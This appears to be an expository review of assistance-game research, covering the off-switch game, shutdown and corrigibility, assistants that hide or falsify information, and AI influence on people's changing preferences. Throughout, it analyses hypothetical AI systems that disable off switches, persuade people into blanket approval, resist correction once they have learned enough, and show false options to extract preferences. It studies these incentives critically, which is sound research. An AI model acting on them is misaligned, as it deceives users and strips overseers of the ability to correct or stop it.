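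The person also has a reason to teach the AI. In one example, someone makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But after seeing two staples, the AI would make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas after seeing one of each it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 on their own items but adds 4.1 to the value of what the AI makes.

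### Which influence the game rules out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that $\theta$ is fixed before the game begins and that neither player can change it. An AI that plans with this assumption has nothing to gain from trying to change what the person wants, for the same reason as the recommender that assumes tastes cannot change.

Even under this assumption, the AI may gain from influencing the person's beliefs and actions by explaining something, prompting the person to reveal a goal, or, in some cases, withholding information.

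Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let preferences vary from round to round but require the whole sequence to be fixed before play. They prove that their guarantees would fail without this restriction. In the simplest case, there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals, and the assistant earns 1 for matching the preference. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would always have been right at least two-thirds of the time. But an adversary that chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can keep the person and assistant from being right more than half the time, however many rounds they play. This shows that learning is much harder when preferences can respond to earlier rounds than when they only vary. It doesn't show that preferences an AI can change are impossible to learn,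 because an AI that shifts someone's tastes is not an adversary of this kind.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same framework to analyze when an AI would let a person stop it. The AI has a plan, which it can carry out without asking or propose to the person, who then either allows it or presses the off switch. The AI can also switch itself off. Only the person knows what the plan is worth to them.

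Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. The three options then have these expected values:

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

$$\text{switch off: } 0$$

$$\text{defer: } 0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring to someone who never errs is worth 6, because that person allows every good plan and stops every bad one. Deferring remains the best option until $e$ reaches 0.4, where deferring and acting are both worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the AI never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

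The result depends on the AI treating the person's decision as information. If the AI instead assumes that it will be switched off at random half the time, waiting is worth only half of 2, so it will act without asking.

The AI also has less reason to defer when it is more confident in its plan. If it gives the plan a probability $p$ of being good, with $p$ above one half, deferring beats acting only when $e < 1 - p$, meaning that the person errs less often than the AI would by following its own best guess. At 95% confidence, the AI will go ahead on its own if the person's error rate is above 5%. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

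Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

A constant error rate is only one way to model mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, under which people rarely err when much is at stake. With 10 points at stake, someone who errs 40% of the time would have a $\beta$ of about 0.04, which is close to choosing at random. The threshold therefore looks distant under this rule, but the rule doesn't represent people who are badly wrong about important decisions because they lack information.

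### If the AI cannot bypass the person

The next step is the author's own extension of the game. When $e$ is above 0.4, the AI does best by acting without permission, so engineers might build a switch that it can't bypass. The AI must then defer or switch itself off. But if it can talk to the person, it may be able to persuade them to approve whatever it proposes, which is worth 2, the same as acting without permission.

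| Person's error rate | Best value without persuasion | Value if persuaded to approve | Gain from persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The secure switch prevents the AI from ignoring the person but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. People who judge well are protected from influence, because an AI that won their automatic approval would lose useful information. Above 0.4, every optimal policy influences the person if persuasion is free and is the only way to affect them.

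If honest explanation cut the person's error rate from 0.5 to 0.2, deferring would be worth 4, twice as much as automatic approval. So the AI gains most from blanket persuasion when it can't improve the person's judgement enough.

If the AI's probabilities are right, persuasion also benefits the person on average, because the AI and the person share a reward. But suppose the plan is actually good only 30% of the time. A person who decides by tossing a coin would lose 2 on average, and one who always approves would lose 4, though the AI would still expect both to gain.

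Some proposals prohibit this kind of influence directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites a 2015 proposal by Soares and colleagues that a corrigible AI (one that accepts correction) should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. The paper's own version requires that the AI not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It allows the AI to encourage them, since doing so might be desirable if the AI's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The off-switch game contains no such prohibitions and relies entirely on the AI's incentives.

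### When the AI is wrong about the reward or the person

Those incentives depend on the AI's estimates of how likely the plan is to be good and how often the person errs. An error in either can lead the AI not to defer. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 5, while acting alone is worth 2. The AI will still act alone if it wrongly puts the plan's chance of being good at 95%, or if it has the right odds for the plan but thinks the person errs 45% of the time.

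In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders. If its model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and it does better unless the orders are always right. In simulations, robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models lacked features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. For example, a robot that thinks its owner cares only about speed and battery life will treat an order to take a long detour around a sleeping baby as a mistake.

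An error about the person's rationality, $\beta$, affects some methods more than others. A robot that picks the preferences that best explain the orders acts the same way whatever $\beta$ it assumes, because a wrong $\beta$ changes only the scale of those preferences, as in RLHF. A Bayesian robot, which would be best if its model were correct, also has prior beliefs, and the $\beta$ it assumes determines how far an order can outweigh them.

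Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first few orders while testing whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if it can't. With a trial of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were missing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an AI that would pass the check and still be dangerous. It can't distinguish a certain good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial and then carries out the bad action every time.

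Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever it learns about the person's preferences, and ignores an order to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. However the person gives orders, that average can't be positive.

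If programmers hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation where the order works if it can. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't reliably help. A large reward makes even a correct AI switch itself off, and a reward that exactly matches what the AI would otherwise have received fails as soon as avoiding the button brings any small benefit. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in an AI that has no incentive to remove it. The example is artificial, but its point is hard to dispute, because people most need an off switch when another part of the system is faulty.

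*Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game will accept shutdown under four conditions. Two of these are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the person has observed. The latter condition fails if someone presses the switch because they noticed a danger that the AI's sensors missed. The AI may still shut down in that case, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

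The way designers collect preferences can also make people look less reliable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes raters who must choose between answers they can't compare. These raters may choose at random and later reverse themselves, which an AI would interpret as error. In the off-switch game, this apparent error raises the AI's estimate of $e$. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if people are only boundedly rational, an AI will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. A reward model that outputs a single score doesn't represent that uncertainty.

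They criticise *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) for modelling an irrational person as one who always picks the worse option. The arithmetic above is equivalent to assuming that the AI meets such a person with probability $e$, so it illustrates the trade-off but is not a realistic account of human error.

Their own solution for shutdown gives the instruction absolute priority over success at the task, so the AI's obedience no longer depends on its estimate of $e$. The AI could still have a reason to influence which instruction the person gives, unless the rule also covers such influence.

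### An AI with nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that deference based on uncertainty would disappear even without a programming error. The institute's article *updated deference* sets out the argument. An uncertain AI lets people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it does not. But it could do better by learning what they know and pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

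We can use the off-switch numbers to work out when this would happen. Suppose the AI can disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan is good, and then decide. If finding out lowers the payoff by $c$, this option is worth $6 - c$, against $6 - 10e$ for deferring, so the AI prefers it whenever $c < 10e$. If the person errs 10% of the time, the AI prefers it for any $c$ below 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the person's decision is the AI's only source of information.

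If the AI learned the right preferences, its refusal to stop would do little harm, but it may learn everything it can and still be wrong. Uncertainty protects people only if it covers what the AI has wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so once people tell it, it no longer needs them.

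Making the AI permanently uncertain about its goal would not help. If it believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to let them decide whether to switch it off. If no evidence can settle a question about the goal, the AI will average over the possible answers and act as though it had a single fixed goal.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, disagreed. He argued that the AI would still let people switch it off, and that the argument should be about an AI that starts with weak assumptions and converges gradually. He also thought finding a rule for learning human values was real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is more useful than a guess at one answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule could be simpler than a full description of human values, but replied that an AI with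 the wrong rule would still pursue the wrong goal and resist correction.

Yudkowsky's argument seems right about an AI that can easily learn without the person. It is weaker when only the person can supply the missing information, or when learning it another way would be worse than putting up with the person's mistakes. Russell's gradual learner may depend on the person for a long time, but nothing in the game guarantees that it will have the right answer when it stops depending on them.

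### People who teach, and assistants who expect it

A more recent reply concerns assistants too confident to notice a correction. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot building with blocks. Two blocks already form a tower, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

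Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 20%, and the person wants A and puts a block at the side. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people simply work towards their goal. Someone who wants A must start at the side, while someone who wants B could start in either place, so the robot updates to

$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

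The robot still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B. So nothing the person can do will produce A, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the person is teaching it. Someone who wanted B would start by placing a block on top, because that makes B obvious, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants A. It reaches this conclusion in four steps. It first models a person who only works towards the goal, then a robot that learns from that person, and then a person who anticipates how that robot will respond. Finally, it works out its own best response to this teaching person.

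But not everyone teaches. With the paper's scoring, in which each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, the author's own calculation gives these average scores when 20% of people want A:

| Assistant's model of the person | People who teach | People who just build |
|---|---|---|
| Just builds | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Teaches | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The second robot does worse with people who just build because half of those who want B start at the side, and it mistakes them for people who want A. Lazarski and Fisac reply to this sort of concern that their robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. That is true for someone who knows how the robot interprets their actions, but someone who doesn't may send it in the wrong direction with an innocent choice.

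The proof covers games in which people can signal every goal with a different action without reducing their reward. The tests used simulations, so they don't show how readily real people would learn the signals. The robot also chooses only among goals already on its list. The method can therefore correct overconfidence about which listed goal is right, but not the paperclip-maker's error.

### How far the games have been scaled

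Solving an assistance game exactly requires planning for every combination of situation and possible goal. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work, including Javdani and colleagues' robot arm, handled at most about ten possible goals, often in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many for any program to list, so the assistant has to use the structure the goals share.

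This is a large step towards handling the variety of things people ask for, but the model of the person is still simple. *AssistanceZero* assumes that a person's actions depend only on their goal and the current situation, not on the history of the interaction. A person in this model can't grow tired of correcting the assistant or come to trust it too much, unless the description of the situation includes such changes.

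Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say its algorithm works well in experiments but isn't guaranteed to play optimally. Their own algorithms have a guarantee for a simpler repeated game. Over many rounds, the person and assistant earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which may suit two cooperating programs better than a person and an assistant.

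## Assistants that withhold information from the people they help

In most of the assistance games described so far, the person and the AI both see the whole situation. Real assistants often see more than their users do. An assistant that has read a codebase or searched fifty web pages chooses what to tell the user, who then has to act on that information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants would ever do better by letting the user see less.

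In a partially observable assistance game, the person and the assistant each receive their own observations and must act on those alone. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected reward. Computing a solution is extremely hard in general, so Emmons and colleagues prove properties that any solution must have and illustrate them with small examples.

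In their first example, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the average reward for running the experiment is −0.5, so the person doesn't run it and both players get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average reward is 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can favour an agent that hides them (deceptive inflation).

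### What counts as interference

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant has another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but which would leave the person better informed. One signal is less informative than another if someone who had only the better signal could produce the worse one from it, adding random noise if necessary. In symbols, the signal $\hat{o}$ is at most as informative as $o$ if there is a rule $F$ such that

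$$\hat{P}(\hat{o} \mid s) = \sum_{o} F(\hat{o} \mid o)\, P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every situation } s$$

Leaving the log off is interference by this definition, because anyone who has the log can erase it and get the same blank page. The definition would not apply if turning on the log slowed the installation, because the two actions would then differ in more than what the person sees.

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person can observe everything the assistant observes, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. They then describe three situations in which an assistant has a reason to interfere, each depending on a different assumption about the person.

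### Knowledge the assistant has no way to share

Suppose a person asks their computer which versions of CUDA they can install. Some of the 10 versions are available, and only some of those work with the person's other software. The assistant can see which ones are compatible, but the person can't. The assistant can't send messages and can only remove versions from the list. The person then picks a version, which is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

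If four versions are available and two of them work, a person who sees the full list will pick one that works half the time. If the assistant removes the two that don't work, the person will always pick one that works. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of policies in this game involves hiding versions. The person doesn't need to know that the assistant is hiding them, and can take the list at face value.

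The incentive depends on the assistant being unable to give the person information they lack. If the assistant can send messages without penalty, with enough room for everything it has observed, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions. The assistant can show the whole list and mention which versions work. It still influences what the person installs, but no longer has to hide anything.

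Emmons and colleagues don't expect this to solve the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. A message must also be credible. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which its human operator can't see. Fetching an item at high speed is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she values the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. The robot can ask her to check the plan, which lowers the payoff by 100. If she treats such requests as routine, asking won't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack probably falls. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she stops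 the robot when it asks.

The robot in this example stays silent even though it shares the operator's goals and can communicate with her. The remedy is a convention about what a request means, which an assistant would undermine by asking about everything. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation on these games, finds that partial observability also makes it harder to design assistants that let people switch them off. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid such problems by assuming that the assistant has no private information.

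### Why more information can seem to hurt

The hidden versions appear to contradict a standard theorem of decision theory. The theorem holds that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore useless information and choose as they would have without it. Yet in the CUDA example, showing the person the full list leads to worse choices.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of one action at a time. If the person knows only that some versions are missing, a shortened list is less informative than the full one. But if they know that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, they can also learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible. The full list shows which versions are available and the shortened list shows which are both available and compatible, so neither could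 be produced from the other. The policy of removing incompatible versions therefore does not interfere with observations, even though each removal does.

They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere in this broader sense. The main idea of the proof is the same as for a single decision-maker. If the assistant in an optimal pair gives the person a blurred signal, it could give the clearer one instead. The person could then blur that signal themselves, act as before, and earn the same reward, so the clearer policy is at least as good.

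The broader definition also covers what people learn from watching an assistant act. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, the only effect of trying the handle in front of the person is to show them that it is locked, so not trying it can count as interference.

The theorem assumes that the person plays their part optimally, and it guarantees only that one such solution exists. It also assumes that nobody else is involved. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) adds an attacker who wants the opposite of what the person wants and hears everything the AI tells them. In one of the paper's games, four situations are equally likely. Knowing the situation lets the person win in two of them and lets the attacker win in the other two. The person wins half the time whether the AI reveals everything or nothing, but three-quarters of the time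 if it reveals only the situations that favour the person.

An informed AI can even harm the person by being willing to help. In another of their games, the AI can speak to the person privately, but the attacker knows the AI exists. Without the AI, the person avoids a risky guess, the attacker plans for a cautious opponent, and the person gets a payoff of 3. With the AI, the person can always guess correctly, so the attacker plans for that and the person gets only 2. The person would be better off if the AI could commit to silence in advance. But once the AI has the answer, sharing it always helps the person, so the attacker has no reason to expect silence.

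### A false choice that reveals a preference

Emmons and colleagues' second incentive arises when the assistant needs information from the person. Someone is choosing between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose their computer for a more important job. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about whether AMD or Intel made the CPU. The assistant doesn't know either preference.

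Suppose both computers on offer today are CPU machines. The person will pick the brand they like, so the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters later. But the assistant can change the display so that one computer appears to be a GPU machine, and then see which one the person picks.

In the paper's example, a choice that gives the person what they favour is worth 1 today and 10 later. If every preference is equally likely, the expected rewards are as follows.

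| Approach | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the true choice | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Show a false choice | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Show the true choice and learn the preference from a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false choice loses the person half a point on average, because they no longer know which brand they are getting, but it gains five points later. Knowing that the assistant sometimes does this would not necessarily protect them, because following the label is still their best immediate choice as long as some GPU labels are genuine.

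This incentive depends on the assumption that people choose whatever has the highest immediate reward and don't use their choices to send messages. Lazarski and Fisac's teaching person could instead pick the first computer to mean "I like GPUs" and the second to mean "I like CPUs", which would also be worth 10.5 and require no false display. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the person and the assistant would need to have agreed on the code.

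Letting the person communicate with the assistant is a better solution. Emmons and colleagues prove that with free communication in both directions, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference of either kind, and the person can choose naturally. They defend the example on the grounds that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about each one. But by the table's numbers, asking is better than the false choice whenever the question loses the person less than half a point, and one answer could serve for many later jobs.

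People must also answer honestly. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their model of imperfect people, honesty is always the person's best choice. But if a person's errors come from random noise instead, and they know in advance that the noise would lead them to the worse option, they may do best to mislead the AI about their preferences.

### A short summary for someone who errs on close calls

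The third incentive requires no private information on either side. A person is about to run a command with one of two flags, or settings. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better flag. A perfect decision-maker would do equally well with the page or the summary.

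Emmons and colleagues assume that the person follows the Boltzmann rule. With the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average, so the person compares 4 with 0. With the full page, they compare 7 with 0 half the time and 1 with 0 the other half. At $\beta = 1$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{summary: } 4 \cdot \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93$$

$$\text{full page: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 7 \cdot \frac{e^7}{e^7+1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 \cdot \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 3.86$$

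A person who reads the summary picks the wrong flag 2% of the time. A person who reads the full page almost never picks the wrong flag when 7 points are at stake, but does so 27% of the time when only 1 point is at stake. Each of those mistakes loses little, but they are frequent enough to make the summary better overall.

One might expect summaries to help most when people make many mistakes. The same calculation at other values of $\beta$ shows the opposite.

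| $\beta$ | Summary | Full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The summary is better than the full page when $\beta$ is above about 0.77. For someone who chooses almost at random between options that differ by $d$, the expected reward is roughly $d/2 + \beta d^2/4$. With the full page, $d$ is 7 or 1, so $d^2$ averages 25, while with the summary $d$ is 4, so $d^2$ is 16. Very error-prone people therefore gain from learning when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds generally when $\beta$ is small enough. They also prove that when $\beta$ is large, withholding information is better if it only concerns how much better the best option is. If the information could change which option is best, people with a large $\beta$ should have it.

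A communication channel doesn't remove this incentive, because neither side has private information to share, but a different model of human error would. If the person picked the wrong flag at a constant rate $e$, both documents would be worth $4(1-e)$, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer the summary. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but the Boltzmann rule doesn't depend on length. In their calculation, the full page does worse only because it shows that some choices hardly matter. An assistant that used this model could therefore withhold information that its user would have handled well.

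A summary may also change what people do next. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who can spend effort gathering more information after hearing an AI's advice. Advice that is easier to interpret can lead to worse decisions, because the person then gathers less information. They may still be satisfied, since they save effort. In the manual-page example, the person loses nothing by reading no further because the summary always names the better flag, but few real summaries are that reliable.

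### Hiding products from a shopper

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which hiding information has both a benefit and a cost. A person chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some products. The assistant can hide products, and the person then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, based on the first attribute. Hiding a product with a low second attribute can keep the person from making a bad choice, but it can also remove a good option, because the product's first attribute may be high.

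Each result is an average over 30,000 trials. In the first experiment, the assistant could see the second attribute of two products, and $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01, the person chose almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for them. As $\beta$ rose, hiding products did more harm because the person could make better use of what they saw. In the second experiment, the number of products whose second attribute the assistant could see ranged from zero to five. An assistant that saw none did worse with each product it hid, while one that saw more had reason to hide more.

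The extreme cases, a person who picks at random and one who always picks the best product they can see, can be worked out exactly. The table below shows the author's own calculation of the average value of the product each person chooses.

| Products hidden | Random choice, assistant sees 2 | Best visible choice, assistant sees 0 | Best visible choice, assistant sees 2 | Best visible choice, assistant sees 5 |
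|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

With two private observations, the assistant should hide four products from the random chooser but only one from the careful chooser. Underestimating the user could therefore do harm. If the assistant treated a careful chooser as a random one and hid four products, the careful chooser's average would fall from 1.33 to 1.21.

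Hiding products also helps a careful shopper less than reporting their attributes would. An assistant that sees the second attribute of all five products can raise the shopper's average to 1.42 by hiding two or three of them. If it could report what it saw, the shopper could add up both attributes of each product and average 1.48.

### Tests with people

Emmons and colleagues did not test these ideas on people, but they suggest doing so in future work. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the hidden-versions idea. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, an AI scored the possible actions, and the system allowed only those that scored close to the best. People who used the system did about 30% better than people who played alone, and more than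 2% better than the AI did by itself. A learning algorithm can use people's results to tune how much choice they keep, so designers don't have to assume a value of $\beta$.

This is good evidence that removing options can help people, at least in a game with a clear score. It is weaker evidence that hiding them can help, because the system only faded the burning tiles that players couldn't select, so players could still see everything the AI had ruled out.

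Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) studied when to show people a computer's prediction in *Should I stay or should I show?*. In existing data on people's decisions, always showing the prediction lowered accuracy at spotting fraudulent emails from about 79% to 76%, but raised accuracy at identifying blurred or noisy images from about 77% to 85%. They trained a policy to show the prediction only where it was likely to help. At its best, the policy reached accuracy of about 81% on emails and 86% on images.

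They then compared this policy with letting people request the prediction themselves, in two studies with 545 participants. On images, accuracy was higher under the policy (80% against 77%). On emails, accuracy didn't differ significantly, perhaps because people followed 96% of the predictions they had requested but only 85% of those they hadn't. These results show that people's use of information can depend on whether they asked for it, which the Boltzmann rule leaves out. They don't show that people do better without accurate information, as the manual-page example would require, because the computer's predictions were sometimes wrong.

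### When withholding is objectionable

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because, as they prove, a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even if they are less certain than they could have been. Ordinary users don't know their assistant's policy, so someone who sees a shortened list of CUDA versions may conclude that the missing ones don't exist. If the assistant has misjudged which versions are compatible, the user has no way to notice.

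A useful test is whether the assistant could admit what it is doing while it does it. A list could end with "six incompatible versions hidden" and a button to show them, and still work as well. A summary could link to the full page. But the false choice of computers would fail if the assistant admitted that that particular GPU label was false. That seems a good reason to object to it even when it earns the person more, particularly since asking the person a question would usually work instead.

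Good intentions are also hard to verify from outside, because the user sees a shorter list whether the assistant removed incompatible versions or a competitor's products. Mattsson and colleagues note that deliberately limiting what an AI tells its users, even for safety, could look like manipulation. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. Overriding it may leave users only slightly worse off. In the manual-page example, a person who insisted on reading the full page would lose about 0.07 on a choice worth nearly 4.

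## Which version of a changing person the AI should serve

Emmons and colleagues could work out whether hiding a product helped their shopper because the shopper's tastes stayed the same. If an assistant changes those tastes, whether it helped may depend on whether we judge by the shopper's old tastes or the new ones. People also change their minds on their own. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant has to disobey either her earlier instruction or her later one.

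"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024) drops the assumption that a person has a single, fixed reward function. It compares eight answers to which reward function an AI should then maximise.

### A person with several reward functions

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule for change becomes

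$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The AI's action $a_t$ now affects both the next situation, $s_{t+1}$, and the person's next cognitive state, $\theta_{t+1}$. Any version of the person can judge any step, including steps at which they are in a different state. People often do this, for example when they object in advance to a future in which somebody has manipulated them into contentment.

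In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy videos. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

| Who judges the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, the original Bob would rate doing nothing at 100 and constant videos at −1,000, while Bob as a conspiracy theorist would rate doing nothing at −1,000 and constant videos at 1,000. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by the standards of every version of the person.

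Suppose the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. He rates the first video -100 but every later one 100, because by then he has become a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, the videos score 800 and doing nothing scores 100. The videos already score higher over three steps (100 against 30), though not over two (0 against 20).

### Eight objectives

In the table, $H$ is the horizon, and each $R$ is the reward for a step as judged by the version of the person in the subscript.

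| Objective | What the AI maximises | Incentive it leaves | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$: the person judges each step as it happens | Make the person easier to please | Can go against what every version of the person wants |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$: the person judges everything at the end | Produce a final self who approves | Earlier objections count for nothing |
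| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$: the person at the start judges everything | Prevent change, or cause it where that serves the first self | Locks in early mistakes and can make later selves miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$: the judge is the person as they would have become without the AI | Change the person where that serves those selves | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have alone |
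| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, using only policies under which the person changes exactly as they would without the AI | None | Rules out teaching and therapy, and often everything except inaction |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the next step only | Influence that pays at once | A less capable system |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$: one chosen version judges everything | Change the person where that serves the chosen version | Somebody has to choose the version |
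| Improvement by every version's standards (ParetoUD) | No sum: every version must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Only influence that every version accepts | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward counts how satisfied people are at each moment, so a defender could argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This argument assumes that 100 points from one Bob mean as much as 100 points from the other. If the original Bob could prevent the change by objecting more strongly, the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

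Carroll and colleagues also describe a case where maximizing real-time reward leads an AI to influence a person who would prefer, both before and after being influenced, that it do nothing. At first, the person rates the AI doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0. After the influence, these ratings rise to 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last earns 185, because the changed person rates both actions higher.

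Final reward makes converting Bob worthwhile for the AI even over a single step, because the new Bob rates the video that converted him at 100.

### The reluctant poet

Judging everything by the person's initial reward function protects the original Bob, because changing him can't change the standard. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him the videos and to revive his interest if he loses it. Relearning his preferences later may not help, since he would ask for the same thing.

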